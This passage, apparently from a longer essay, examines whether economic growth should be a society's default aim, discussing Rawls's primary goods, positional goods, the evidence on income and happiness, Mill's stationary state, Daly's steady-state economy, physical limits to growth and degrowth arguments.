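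Jaeggi and Kelly both expect solutions to create new problems, but Jaeggi would want more than a small surplus of good over bad. In the river basin, she would ask whether people noticed the salmon disappearing, understood why, and could still change course. If the power company stopped anyone from counting the fish, that would be regression even if the combined index rose that year.

A government that runs a secret police poses a difficulty for Jaeggi's account, because it may become very good at learning how to deal with dissent. She can say that it has misunderstood the problem, which is the dissenters' complaints, and that arresting the dissenters only hides it. That seems right, but it depends on a judgement about whose complaints matter, and that judgement can't come from the idea of learning alone. Learning also doesn't settle every conflict between goods. Two towns on the same river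 could study the same evidence honestly, and one might keep its dam while the other removed its dam to bring back the salmon.

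## Whether wealth is useful whatever one's aims

Income can keep growing after child mortality and literacy have reached their limits. Pursuing it also seems to avoid disputes about aims, because the two towns on the river could spend extra money on opposite projects, one repairing its dam and the other removing it. If wealth helps everyone in this way, a society can pursue it before deciding how to use it.

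### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about the world, but not their own class, talents or aims. Since they can't judge a society by how well it serves their aims, Rawls has them compare societies by the primary goods they could expect in each, mainly rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He assumes they would rather have more of these goods than less, whatever their aims turn out to be.

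Under the rules Rawls attached to his list, a society that can establish basic liberties may not trade them for income, and it may allow inequalities of wealth only if they improve the position of the worst-off. MacAskill's version for whole societies, which starts with material abundance, has no such rules, so a society could score well on abundance even if that abundance left some of its members worse off.

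In 1973 the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each argued that even Rawls's version is not neutral. Nagel argued that primary goods are more useful for some aims than for others. Money and freedom help a person with an individual plan much more than they help someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of community. Schwartz imagined a person who agrees to a society that prefers more wealth to less, and then discovers that she is a socialist who finds such a society unacceptable. Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, observes that both critics treat the people behind the veil, whom Rawls calls "theoretically defined individuals", as if they would later live in the society they chose. But the objection doesn't depend on that assumption, because real socialists would have to live under the principles.

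Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, makes the objection more exact by arguing that wanting more wealth is always rational only if nobody has a conflicting aim that matters more to them. Kis compares a society of private property, markets and voluntary associations with one in which people share claims to property, owe help to particular neighbours and relatives, and belong to groups they were born into. Incomes will probably grow faster in the market society, so a rule that favours more income also favours that society, even over the objections of people who think the other kind of life is better.

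Allen Buchanan defended Rawls in 1975 by arguing that rational people know they could be wrong about the good, so they should want wealth, which they could use differently if they changed their minds. This is an argument from option value. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who believes that, in a world with so much misery, he should work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that he may become a hedonist in old age, but if he saves for that possibility, he fails to live by his present convictions. The example works less well against earning money than against keeping it, since an ascetic with a higher income has more to give away.

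### Turning down the surplus

Rawls had already considered people who, "for religious or other reasons", turn out not to want more. He writes that behind the veil of ignorance it is still rational for them to ask for a larger share, because they are "not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to". Someone given too small a share can't simply choose to have more.

The Amish are good evidence for this reply. They refuse much of what the American economy offers, yet their numbers grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024. But they needed help from the law. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

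The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why refusing may not be enough. An economy can produce more material goods, such as food and washing machines, but not more positional goods, which are valued for their rank or limited in number, such as senior jobs and quiet beaches. When everyone's income grows, people bid up the price of positional goods without increasing the supply.

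Suppose a town has 100 households and ten plots on the shore of a lake, which it rents each year to the highest bidders. Every household will pay up to a quarter of its income for a plot. A fisherman with an income of 44,000 is the tenth-richest, and the next two households earn 40,000 each. The ten richest get the plots by paying just over 10,000, the most that the eleventh would offer. Then a new factory lets every household double its income, and all do except the fisherman, who prefers his free afternoons. The rent rises to about 20,000. He would pay at most 11,000, so he loses his plot, although his income and the price of food have not changed.

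The nine neighbours who keep their plots pay twice as much for the same shore, but they also have twice as much left for everything else, so growth has made them better off. The town could share the rent equally among all households, which would give the fisherman 2,000 a year, but he would still be without a plot. That would be a loss even if he envied no one. Rawls assumes that people behind the veil want as high an absolute score as possible and don't compare themselves with others. But for a positional good, a person's absolute score depends on what others can pay.

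Hirsch applied the same reasoning to education. If employers hire the best-qualified fifth of applicants, and everyone studies two years longer, the same people get the jobs two years later. Someone who declines the extra study loses a job they could once have had. This is true only to the extent that employers use education to rank people, because what students learn may also make them better at their work.

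The supply of good places can sometimes grow, too. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger (2017) compiled house prices for 14 rich countries since 1870. After inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the middle of the twentieth century, even though incomes grew. They think railways and other transport helped by bringing more land within reach of cities. Prices then rose steeply, and higher land prices account for about 80 per cent of the increase. Hirsch's mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether people can open up new places.

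Evidence on ordinary prices is mixed. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied a charity's gifts of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in 653 Kenyan villages. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, and neighbours who received nothing also spent more, because the recipients bought from them. In remote villages in the Philippines, by contrast, Deon Filmer and colleagues (2023) found that a government programme which paid most households raised the price of fresh, protein-rich foods such as eggs. Stunting then became more common among children whose families did not qualify. A family that qualified but refused the money would face the same prices.

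Wealth also changes what people need to take part in society. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A person who wants to live simply can ignore some of these standards, but not all. For example, if the other families in a village buy cars and the bus company closes the route, a family that doesn't want a car may need one.

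### Wealth as a means and as power

Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argues that the charge of bias against communal ways of life rests on a misreading of liberal theory. How hard it is to pursue any way of life depends on how many other people freely choose to share it. If socialists can't persuade enough others, they will find it hard to gather the resources for a socialist community, but Kymlicka does not count this as bias.

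Kis answers that people can destroy a communal way of life without choosing to. In his example, households with a surplus give to those with a shortage and expect the same help when they need it. One year some sell part of their surplus instead, each assuming that the others will go on giving. So many do this that families in need have to borrow, their debts leave them nothing to give in later years, and the system of gifts collapses. Kis doesn't share the communalists' view that the law should restrict property to prevent this, but he thinks it is wrong to infer from such a history that people preferred the market.

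In these cases, wealth is useful in two ways, as a means and as power. As a means, it gives people things that work regardless of what others have. A course of antibiotics cures an infection just as well if the neighbours can afford it too. As power, it lets its owner outbid other people, hire them or influence their government, which requires having more than they do. Doubling everybody's wealth therefore gives them more means without giving anyone more power. A person who declines the increase keeps the same means but loses power, because others now have more.

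MacAskill cites the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretopia", in which AI makes so much available that everyone can get far more of what they want by working together. Drexler argues that most people should care much more about whether this abundance arrives than about enlarging their share of it. His argument is convincing for medicine, food and shelter, but less so for goods such as shoreline or political influence, where people's shares matter more than the total.

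A society may find it even harder than a household does to turn down wealth. For more than two centuries Japan's rulers strictly limited foreign trade and contact. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, and the next year Japan agreed to open two ports. Wealth is thus useful to a society for almost any purpose partly because other societies may use theirs against it. That is a reason to keep up with them, but it doesn't show that everyone benefits when all societies grow richer.

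Rawls assumes that people can adjust their aims to their situation, and the fisherman might learn to enjoy living inland. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he also accepted that no society can have room for every way of life. The loss of some ways of life therefore doesn't prove injustice, but it does count against calling wealth neutral.

### What income does for wellbeing

If wealth were useful for nearly any aim, richer people should on average be more satisfied with their lives, and so should richer societies. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones in any given year, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since 1946, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. In a 2022 restatement, Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor agree that richer countries are also happier at any one time, but claim that over the long run happiness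 does not rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster. They look at long periods because happiness falls in recessions and then recovers, which can make growth seem to have a lasting effect.

Their explanation is that people judge their income by what others have, so a rise for everyone cancels out. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) supports this. Americans in his data were less happy when their neighbours earned more, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount.

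Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the Easterlin paradox in 2008, using surveys from several decades and more than 130 countries. They found that wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The slope was similar between countries and within them, and they found no income at which it flattened. Rich countries were happier than poor ones, which should not be the case if only rank within a country mattered. They also found that wellbeing had risen with growth in Japan and much of Europe. The United States is harder for them to explain, because real income per person there roughly tripled between 1946 and 2014 but average happiness did not rise. On their slope, wellbeing should have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations.

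Other researchers have asked whether money stops helping a person at some point. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving once household income reached about $75,000, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. He found that mood rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

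Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed these data together in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, mood improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most others it kept rising at a steady rate, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000. They concluded that the questions used in the 2010 study measured degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. They also pointed out that the effect is small. The median mood of people with $250,000 a year was only about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than that of people with $15,000.

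Comparisons of this kind don't prove that money causes the difference, since cheerful people may earn more. A Swedish study of lottery players by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) avoids this problem, because chance decided who won. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but had little effect on how happy they said they felt. However, the winners' neighbours didn't also become richer, so the study can't show what would happen if everyone won.

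For the same reason, such evidence is a poor guide to societies with incomes many times today's. Going from $15,000 to $250,000 is about four doublings. If the pattern held, an economy a thousand times larger per person, or ten doublings, would raise people's mood by about 12 points. But the Americans with $250,000 were rich compared with those around them, and part of their advantage may come from rank, which growth can't give to everyone. And no one has observed a society where money could buy, for example, another century of healthy life, which might do far more good than anything the rich can buy now. The surveys give reason to doubt that happiness stops rising at the incomes now common in rich countries, but they don't show whether a thousandfold increase would be worth much.

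### Growth as a means, and as a rate

The strongest evidence for growth concerns poor people. The share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from about 38 per cent in 1990 to about 9 per cent in 2024, measured by the $2.15-a-day line that the World Bank used until 2025. David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay (2016) compared about 120 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent rose, on average, as fast as everyone else's. Wanting to live simply may be a good reason to refuse a third car, but it has no bearing on whether a family should be able to afford enough food.

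The economist Tyler Cowen extends the case to rich countries in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He wants societies to maximize sustainable growth while treating human rights as nearly absolute, and to care about people in the distant future almost as much as people alive today. Small differences in the growth rate then matter a great deal. He calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, the country would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He also thinks that a much richer society will eventually be better by most of the standards people care about, so they don't need to agree on exactly how to rank them.

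Cowen wants to grow "Wealth Plus", which includes leisure, work done at home and the benefits of a good environment as well as what GDP measures. This answers part of Nagel and Schwartz's objection, since the fisherman's free afternoons would count. But someone has to decide how many afternoons are worth one factory shift, and people with different ideas of a good life will disagree about that.

Benjamin Friedman, another economist, argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth also makes societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. People compare their lives with their own past and with other people's lives. When most of them are living better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and are more willing to accept immigrants, minorities and help for the poor. When incomes stagnate, people can feel better off only by comparison with others, and not everyone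 can have more than others. He points to the fast growth in the United States after the Second World War, which preceded the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and to the hard times of the late nineteenth century, when southern states introduced racial segregation.

The history does not always fit this account. Friedman himself treats the Great Depression as an exception, because the United States responded to it with the New Deal. Ku Klux Klan membership peaked in the 1920s, when the economy as a whole was growing. With only a few national histories, researchers can't separate the effect of growth from the effects of wars, court decisions and political movements. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles Buchanan and Powell's theory that people become more inclusive when they feel secure.

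If Friedman's argument is correct, tolerance depends on the rate of growth, and no level of wealth would ever be enough to secure it, which is awkward for anyone who values wealth only as a means. People in a society ten times as rich as today's could become hostile to outsiders if their incomes stopped rising.

Public finances can depend on growth in a similar way. Suppose a government borrows 3 per cent of national income every year. If national income grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms, the debt settles at a little over 60 per cent of national income. At 1 per cent growth it settles at about 300 per cent, and at zero growth it never stops rising. The government could stabilise the debt without growth by raising taxes or spending less. Until it does, its citizens may have to keep getting richer to stabilise the debt, even after most of them have everything they want.

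## The stationary state as a rival default

Debt repayment and tolerance may both depend on growth, so stopping it looks dangerous. The economist Herman Daly thought the evidence for this came from economies built to grow. In *Towards a Steady State Economy*, Daly (2008) compares a growth economy to an aeroplane, which crashes if it tries to hover, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter. He belonged to a line of writers who recommend an economy of constant size as a goal. If they are right, growth is only one possible default, and people who want to leave the great questions open could equally well stop economic growth while they think.

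### Mill's case for stopping

Economists before the middle of the nineteenth century expected growth to end, and most of them dreaded it. They thought that as capital accumulated, profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest more. Inventions and investment abroad could only delay this. Adam Smith assumed that most people would then be poor, because population would keep rising while wealth did not.

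In 1848 John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* that population growth was to blame for falling wages in a stationary state. Suppose an economy pays 1,000 workers 10 each and then stops growing. If the number of workers rises by 1 per cent a year, each will get 3.7 after a century. If couples have only enough children to replace themselves, each worker will still get 10. A growing economy needs the same restraint, because wages don't rise if capital and population both double. Mill thought restraint might come more easily in a stationary state, where everyone could see that a newcomer would find work only by taking somebody's place.

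He also disliked the life that growth required, with its "trampling, crushing, elbowing". In the best state, he wrote, "no one is poor, no one desires to be richer", and nobody fears that other people's ambition will push them back. He thought that more production still mattered in poor countries, but that rich ones needed fewer births and a fairer distribution of wealth, and he suggested limiting how much anyone could inherit. He wanted people to have solitude and wild places, and hoped they would choose to stop growing long before they had to.

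Mill's most influential claim is that when capital and population stop growing, there need be "no stationary state of human improvement". Morals, learning and what he called the Art of Living could keep improving, probably faster, once people thought less about getting ahead. Invention could also continue, but it would shorten the working day, and he doubted that any machine had yet done so.

Mill made a good case that people can live well without growth, but he was less good at judging when they had enough. Hardly anyone today would wish that Britain's economy had stopped growing in 1848, when he wrote. About a quarter of British children then died before the age of five, and income per person was roughly a ninth of what it is now. Doctors might have discovered vaccines in a stationary Britain, but clean water and hospitals for everyone took a great deal of new capital.

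### Keynes and Rawls on when to stop

Keynes set a later date. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, if there were no great wars and no great increase in population. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to feel superior. Relative needs may have no limit, but he expected people who had met their absolute needs to prefer spending their energies on non-economic purposes, and to share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. Until then, he thought, they would have to go on treating avarice as useful.

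Incomes in Britain and the United States are now about five times as high as in 1930, despite a world war and a fourfold increase in the world's population, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to distribution, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the later productivity gains. Another explanation is that people work to keep up with each other, as the households bidding for lakeside plots had to. Redistribution could bring about much of what Keynes expected if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, people would need to limit the competition itself.

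Under Rawls's "just savings principle" in *A Theory of Justice*, each generation should save for the next according to a rule its members would want earlier generations to have followed. The purpose of saving is to establish just institutions and protect basic liberties. Once those are secure, required net saving falls to zero, although each generation must still maintain what it inherited. Rawls thought great wealth was unnecessary for a good society and could hinder one. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he said he did not want to rule out Mill's stationary state.

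These two stopping points can be far apart. A country could have fair courts, good schools and secure liberties while many of its people die of cancers that another fifty years of investment would cure. Under Rawls's principle, it could stop there. Keynes would presumably say that it still had absolute needs to meet.

### Daly's steady-state economy

Mill described the stationary state mostly in terms of capital, wages and population, and Daly redefined it in physical terms. *The Economics of the Steady State* (Daly, 1974) defines a steady-state economy as one that keeps its stock of physical goods and its population constant, each at "some chosen, desirable level", with a low throughput. Throughput is the flow of materials and energy that an economy takes from nature and returns as waste.

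People benefit from the services that goods provide, and throughput is the cost of having the goods. Daly measures efficiency by comparing the two:

service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

Suppose a town owns 1,000 power drills that last ten years, so it must replace 100 a year. If manufacturers make drills that last twenty years, it must replace only 50. If neighbours then share and need only 500 drills, it must replace only 25. The town's throughput of drills has fallen by three quarters, but people can drill as many holes as before. The factory's output has also fallen by three quarters, which would count as a loss in the national accounts. Progress in a steady state consists of improvements like these.

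The same reasoning applies to people. In a constant population, births each year equal the population divided by life expectancy, so 8 billion people who live to 80 would have 100 million babies a year. The world now has about 130 million births a year and about 60 million deaths.

In 1990 Daly gave three rules for keeping throughput within natural limits:

- People should harvest renewable resources, such as fish and timber, no faster than they grow back.
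- They should use up non-renewable resources, such as oil, no faster than they develop renewable substitutes.
- They should release wastes no faster than the environment can absorb them.

Carbon dioxide emissions break the third rule, for example, because land and oceans absorb only about half of what people emit each year.

Daly allows a society to grow or shrink to a new level, and then settle again, if technical and moral changes make the move possible and desirable. He admits that choosing the level is a hard question of ecology and ethics. But he thinks learning how to stay at any level is more urgent, because a society that knows the best size but can't stop growing will grow past it.

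### Quotas, income limits and birth licences

In *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*, Daly (1974) proposes that the government auction the right to extract each basic resource, of which he counts three or four hundred. Quotas could start at last year's level and fall by, say, 2 per cent a year, which would halve extraction in about 34 years. Buyers could resell their rights, and the government could pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. He wants to control extraction because limiting it also limits waste, and there are far fewer mines, wells and ports to monitor than chimneys and drainpipes.

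He prefers quotas to taxes because a tax leaves the total free to rise as people get richer. A government could raise the tax in response, but it would have to keep guessing how much was enough. A quota fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, which may be painful if demand for fuel suddenly jumps. Related caps do work in the European Union, which has limited emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005 and has seen them fall by about half.

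The second institution sets a minimum income and a maximum for both income and wealth. Daly considers this the most important of the three, because politicians could no longer tell the poor to wait for growth.

Few people have accepted the third institution, a market in birth licences. The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested in the 1960s that the state give each woman the right to about two children and let people buy and sell these rights. Daly concedes in a note that the plan had received little support, "even from Boulding himself", and says depletion quotas don't depend on it. A poor woman might sell her right to a child because she needs the money, and the state would have to decide what to do about a birth without a licence. China enforced its one-child policy with fines and, in many cases, forced abortions.

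Falling birth rates have since changed the problem. South Korean women now have about 0.75 children each, and at that rate each generation will be little more than a third as large as the last. *Building The New Equilibrium Economy* (Humm, 2026) reports that the government spends tens of billions a year to encourage births, with little success. A country in this position could reach Daly's constant population only if its people had more children.

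### A steady state also runs down

In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), Daly's teacher Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that even a steady-state economy cannot stay the same size for ever in a finite environment, because it keeps turning concentrated ores and fuels into scattered waste. If people replace their copper goods every twenty years and recover 95 per cent of the metal each time, half of it will be gone after about 270 years. At 99 per cent, that takes nearly 1,400 years. Georgescu-Roegen therefore wanted the population to shrink until organic farming could feed it.

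The physicist and economist Robert Ayres replied in 1999 that the Earth keeps receiving sunlight, and that with enough energy people could in principle recover scattered materials indefinitely. Georgescu-Roegen's objection is stronger against an economy that runs on fossil fuels than against one that runs on sunlight. Daly had in any case never promised "eternal life for the economic system". He wanted it to die of old age, and the Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

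### The arithmetic of endless growth

Something that grows by 2.3 per cent a year becomes about ten times as large in a century and ten thousand times as large in four. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, applies this rate, which is close to the past century's, to the world's energy use of about 18 trillion watts. In just over 400 years, people would use as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. After about 1,300 years they would use as much as the Sun produces, and 1,100 years later as much as all the stars in the Milky Way.

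A new source of energy such as nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and has to be warmer to radiate more. Murphy calculates the average surface temperature T, in kelvins, as

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) ÷ 4σ]^¼ + 33

where F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases. The remaining term, p, is the heat from human activity, spread over the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. It is now about 0.1 watts per square metre, which gives 288 kelvins, or 15°C. If p grows tenfold a century, it will reach about 2,000 in some 430 years, and T will be 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water.

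Murphy does not predict this, because he expects energy use to stop growing much sooner and thinks its growth is already slowing. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) uses a simple model linking population, invention and productivity. It finds that waste heat either limits growth in a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible values are assumed. Moving industry off the Earth would postpone the limit.

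In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, makes a similar argument about total output. He calculates that if the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He concludes that growth must slow down, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a catastrophe. He doesn't think a gentle slowdown is the most likely of these, since growth has accelerated over the long run and advanced AI might accelerate it again.

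But an argument that growth must end within ten thousand years is not a reason to end it this century. Daly's case for ending it that soon relies on an economic limit, the point at which further physical growth does people more harm than good. Governments can't easily tell when they have reached it, because national accounts count the cost of cleaning up a polluted river as additional output.

### Growth in value without more materials

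Economists often reply that growth means more value, which need not require more materials, just as a better novel uses no more paper than a bad one. The energy used per unit of world output has fallen by about 1.1 per cent a year, but total energy use has kept rising.

Murphy answers first that efficiency also has physical limits. LED lamps, for instance, are already within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. His second answer is that if half the economy depends on physical resources that have stopped growing, while total output grows tenfold a century, the physical half will shrink to 5 per cent of the economy in a hundred years and 0.5 per cent in two hundred. Food and energy would then cost next to nothing compared with incomes, and one person could buy them all. He thinks their price would stop falling well before that point, and that growth would stop as a result.

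The second answer is weaker than it looks. Air is free, yet nobody has bought it all up. Growth also doesn't have to stop if people keep spending a large share of their income on physical goods. Suppose they always spend half of it on food, energy and materials, whose supply never increases, and half on services that improve by 2 per cent a year. Statisticians weight each kind of growth by its share of spending, so they would report growth of 1 per cent a year as long as the services kept improving.

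It is less clear that services could keep improving for thousands of years. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would reach this total in about 9,150 years. For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better. He calls this conceivable but sees no reason to expect it.

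The official figures may well keep rising without any such increase in how good life is, as a defender of endless growth can point out, because they measure what people pay for at the margin. But then the later growth would be worth very little, and there would be no reason to make it a society's default.

The reply also weakens the case for a steady state less than its supporters suppose. Daly says people are free to redefine growth as an increase in non-material services, because his limits apply to physical stocks. A society could hold its throughput constant while its music, medicine and friendships improved for as long as they could, which is close to what Mill hoped for.

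### Who stops, and at what level

Choosing a steady state means taking a side in a dispute about justice, even though it sounds more neutral than growth because it asks people only to stay where they are. The world uses about 2,250 watts of energy per person, but the average American uses roughly 9,000 and the average Indian about 900. If every country stopped at its present level, Indians would permanently have a tenth of what Americans have. If everyone received an equal share of the same total, Americans would have to manage with a quarter of what they use now. Both policies would end growth, so that goal alone doesn't settle which one to adopt.

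Daly holds that the unmet needs of the poor are a better argument for redistribution than for growth. He has a point arithmetically, since an equal share of world income would lift everybody out of extreme poverty. But poor countries have reduced poverty mainly by growing, and rich countries have never given away nearly as much income as redistribution would require. Capping total world income before the transfers are secure risks other people's lives. Advocates of degrowth try to avoid this problem by proposing planned reductions in rich countries alone. Redistribution also can't meet needs that nobody can yet meet, such as a cure for dementia.

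Someone also has to enforce the caps. Mill himself warned that a country should not fall far behind its neighbours if it wants to stay independent. If one country stops growing and its equally large neighbour grows by 2 per cent a year, the neighbour's economy will be three times as large after 56 years, and the stationary country may be as outmatched as Japan was when Perry's ships arrived. The alternative is an agreement that binds every major power, with inspectors and penalties. Daly wants to cap the total, leave individuals free within it, and set the caps far enough below the danger point that enforcement can be loose. Even so, whoever set the world's quotas would have great power and might be difficult to remove.

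Critics also fear conflict. Tim Morgan, in *It's the end of growth as we know it* (2026), writes that growth allows one person to get richer without making another poorer, and that without it minorities can gain only at the majority's expense. (He also claims that meaningful growth has already ended, although world output is still rising by about 3 per cent a year.) The fear is justified for whatever the cap covers, since one firm can get a larger share of the iron quota only if another gets a smaller one. It is exaggerated for welfare, because neighbours who share drills all gain. Japan is mildly reassuring, since it has remained a peaceful democracy even though its income per person has grown by less than 1 per cent a year since the early 1990s. But its income did still grow, and it was already rich when growth slowed.

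Humm's November 2026 essay applies Mill's hope to an age of AI. He asks whether automation and shrinking populations might suit each other, with machines taking over work that there are fewer people to do. This would remove one common reason for growth, the need for more workers to support the old. It would not settle who receives the income once most of it comes from machines, and Mill's stationary state was attractive largely because he had an answer to that question. Humm wants societies to maximise prosperity instead of growth, but if prosperity has no upper limit, a society that maximises it will never have a reason to stop pursuing more.

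Any stopping rule therefore depends on a view of how much is enough. For Mill, it is enough when nobody is poor or wants to be richer; for Keynes, when people have met their absolute needs; and for Rawls, when just institutions are secure. Daly, in *Top 10 Policies for a Steady State Economy*, writes of a flow of resources "sufficient for a good life", but people who disagree about what a good life is will also disagree about how large that flow must be.

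A rule of continued growth leaves open when to use the wealth. Keynes retells a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a tailor asks a professor to pay a bill of £2,000. The professor offers to double it if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year before, and he will never be paid. The mathematician Frank Ramsey met the same problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he asked how much a nation should save if it cares equally about all generations. He assumed that there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and had people save until they reached or approached it. Without such a ceiling there may be no best plan, because waiting one more year can always be better. Economists who leave out the ceiling usually give later enjoyment less weight, and then they have to say how much less. People who want society to grow now and let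 its descendants decide what the wealth is for face the same problem, unless they can say what would give some generation a reason to stop saving and decide.

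## Degrowth and environmental objections to growth after AGI

Degrowth researchers think that people in rich countries already have a reason to stop pursuing economic growth. Degrowth means a planned, democratic reduction of material and energy use in those countries, aimed at wellbeing rather than GDP. Its supporters expect GDP to fall as a result, though that isn't their goal. In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) use "post-growth" more broadly, for any society that can meet everyone's needs without pursuing GDP growth. The term covers Daly's steady-state economy as well as degrowth.

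Most of this research concerns economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Some forecasts for a world with AGI predict annual growth of 18 or even 30 per cent. Growth that fast would make the environmental objections more urgent and might change their implications.

### The arguments for degrowth

Supporters of degrowth rely on three independent arguments. The environmental argument is that producing more requires more materials and energy, so a growing economy does increasing damage. If this is true, a country's economy might have to shrink even if its people would enjoy a higher income.

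One argument for degrowth is that extra income adds little to wellbeing in rich countries. Kallis and colleagues report that countries reach the first seven UN development goals, which include good health, schooling and safe water, at a GDP of around $15,000 per person. They also cite the Genuine Progress Indicator, which distinguishes harmful economic activity from useful activity and peaked worldwide, per person, in 1978. But anyone compiling such an index has to price pollution and lost forests, which raises the same problem as weighing salmon against purchases. The surveys described earlier also found no income at which life satisfaction stops rising.

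The political argument is that growth shapes institutions and aims. Governments rely on it to keep people employed and to service debts, so they may pursue it even if voters would rather have more free time. The economist Parrique, in *A response to the Financial Times*, calls this "the hegemony of growth", a phrase from the historian Matthias Schmelzer. The argument matters to anyone who values openness, even if growth does no environmental harm, because a society that can't stop growing has lost an option. Kallis and colleagues describe computer models of Canada and France which suggest that governments could reduce their dependence on growth. In these models, shorter working hours keep people employed without growth, and transfers or a job guarantee reduce inequality, though public debt rises.

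### Whether output can grow while damage falls

The environmental argument depends on how far countries can "decouple" GDP from resource use and pollution. If a country's GDP grows by 3 per cent in a year and its emissions rise by only 1 per cent, economists call this relative decoupling. They call it absolute decoupling if emissions fall while GDP grows. Kallis and colleagues call decoupling sufficient only if emissions fall fast enough to keep the economy within environmental limits.

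Haberl, Wiedenhofer and Virág (2020), in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, drew on 835 peer-reviewed articles and found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrial countries had recently cut their carbon dioxide emissions while growing. They concluded that decoupling at the rates seen so far would not achieve the cuts that climate targets require. The record for materials is worse. According to Kallis and colleagues, reviews have found no sustained absolute decoupling of GDP from material use. A country may extract less at home, but it often imports more goods made from materials mined or grown elsewhere. Carbon emissions are easier to eliminate than material use because a wind farm can replace a coal plant, while a house still has to be built from something.

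Efficiency improvements also save less energy than engineers expect because of the rebound effect. When a car needs less petrol per kilometre, driving gets cheaper, so people drive further or spend the savings on something else that takes energy to make. Kallis and colleagues cite estimates that the rebound cancels 78 to 101 per cent of the expected savings across whole economies, including the United States and Britain. An improvement that should save 100 units of energy would therefore save 22 at the low end of that range and slightly increase energy use at the high end.

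In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) identified 11 high-income countries, including Britain, Germany and Sweden, that achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, and tested whether they were cutting emissions fast enough. According to the University of Leeds' *Green growth not happening in high-income countries*, at those rates the 11 would take over 200 years on average to bring their emissions close to zero, and would emit more than 27 times their fair share of what the world can still emit if warming is to stay within 1.5°C. The Express Tribune's *High-income countries' 'green growth' falls short of target* reports that they cut emissions by an average of 1.6 per cent a year, when a fair share would have required cuts of 30 per cent a year by 2025.

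These figures depend on how Vogel and Hickel define a fair share, and they support degrowth less than they seem to. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year while its emissions fall by 1.6 per cent. Its emissions per unit of output are then falling by about 3.5 per cent a year. If output shrank by 2 per cent a year instead and technology improved just as fast, emissions would fall by 5.5 per cent a year, which is more than three times the original rate but far below 30 per cent. A planned reduction could cut emissions faster by starting with the most polluting activities, such as private flights, but most of the gap would remain.

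Kallis and colleagues accept that decoupling is possible and claim only that growth makes the necessary cuts harder. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, makes a similar concession about policy by treating sufficiency (using less) and efficiency (using less per unit) as complementary. A city can do both, for example by letting people avoid some journeys, shifting others from cars to trains, and improving the engines of the remaining cars.

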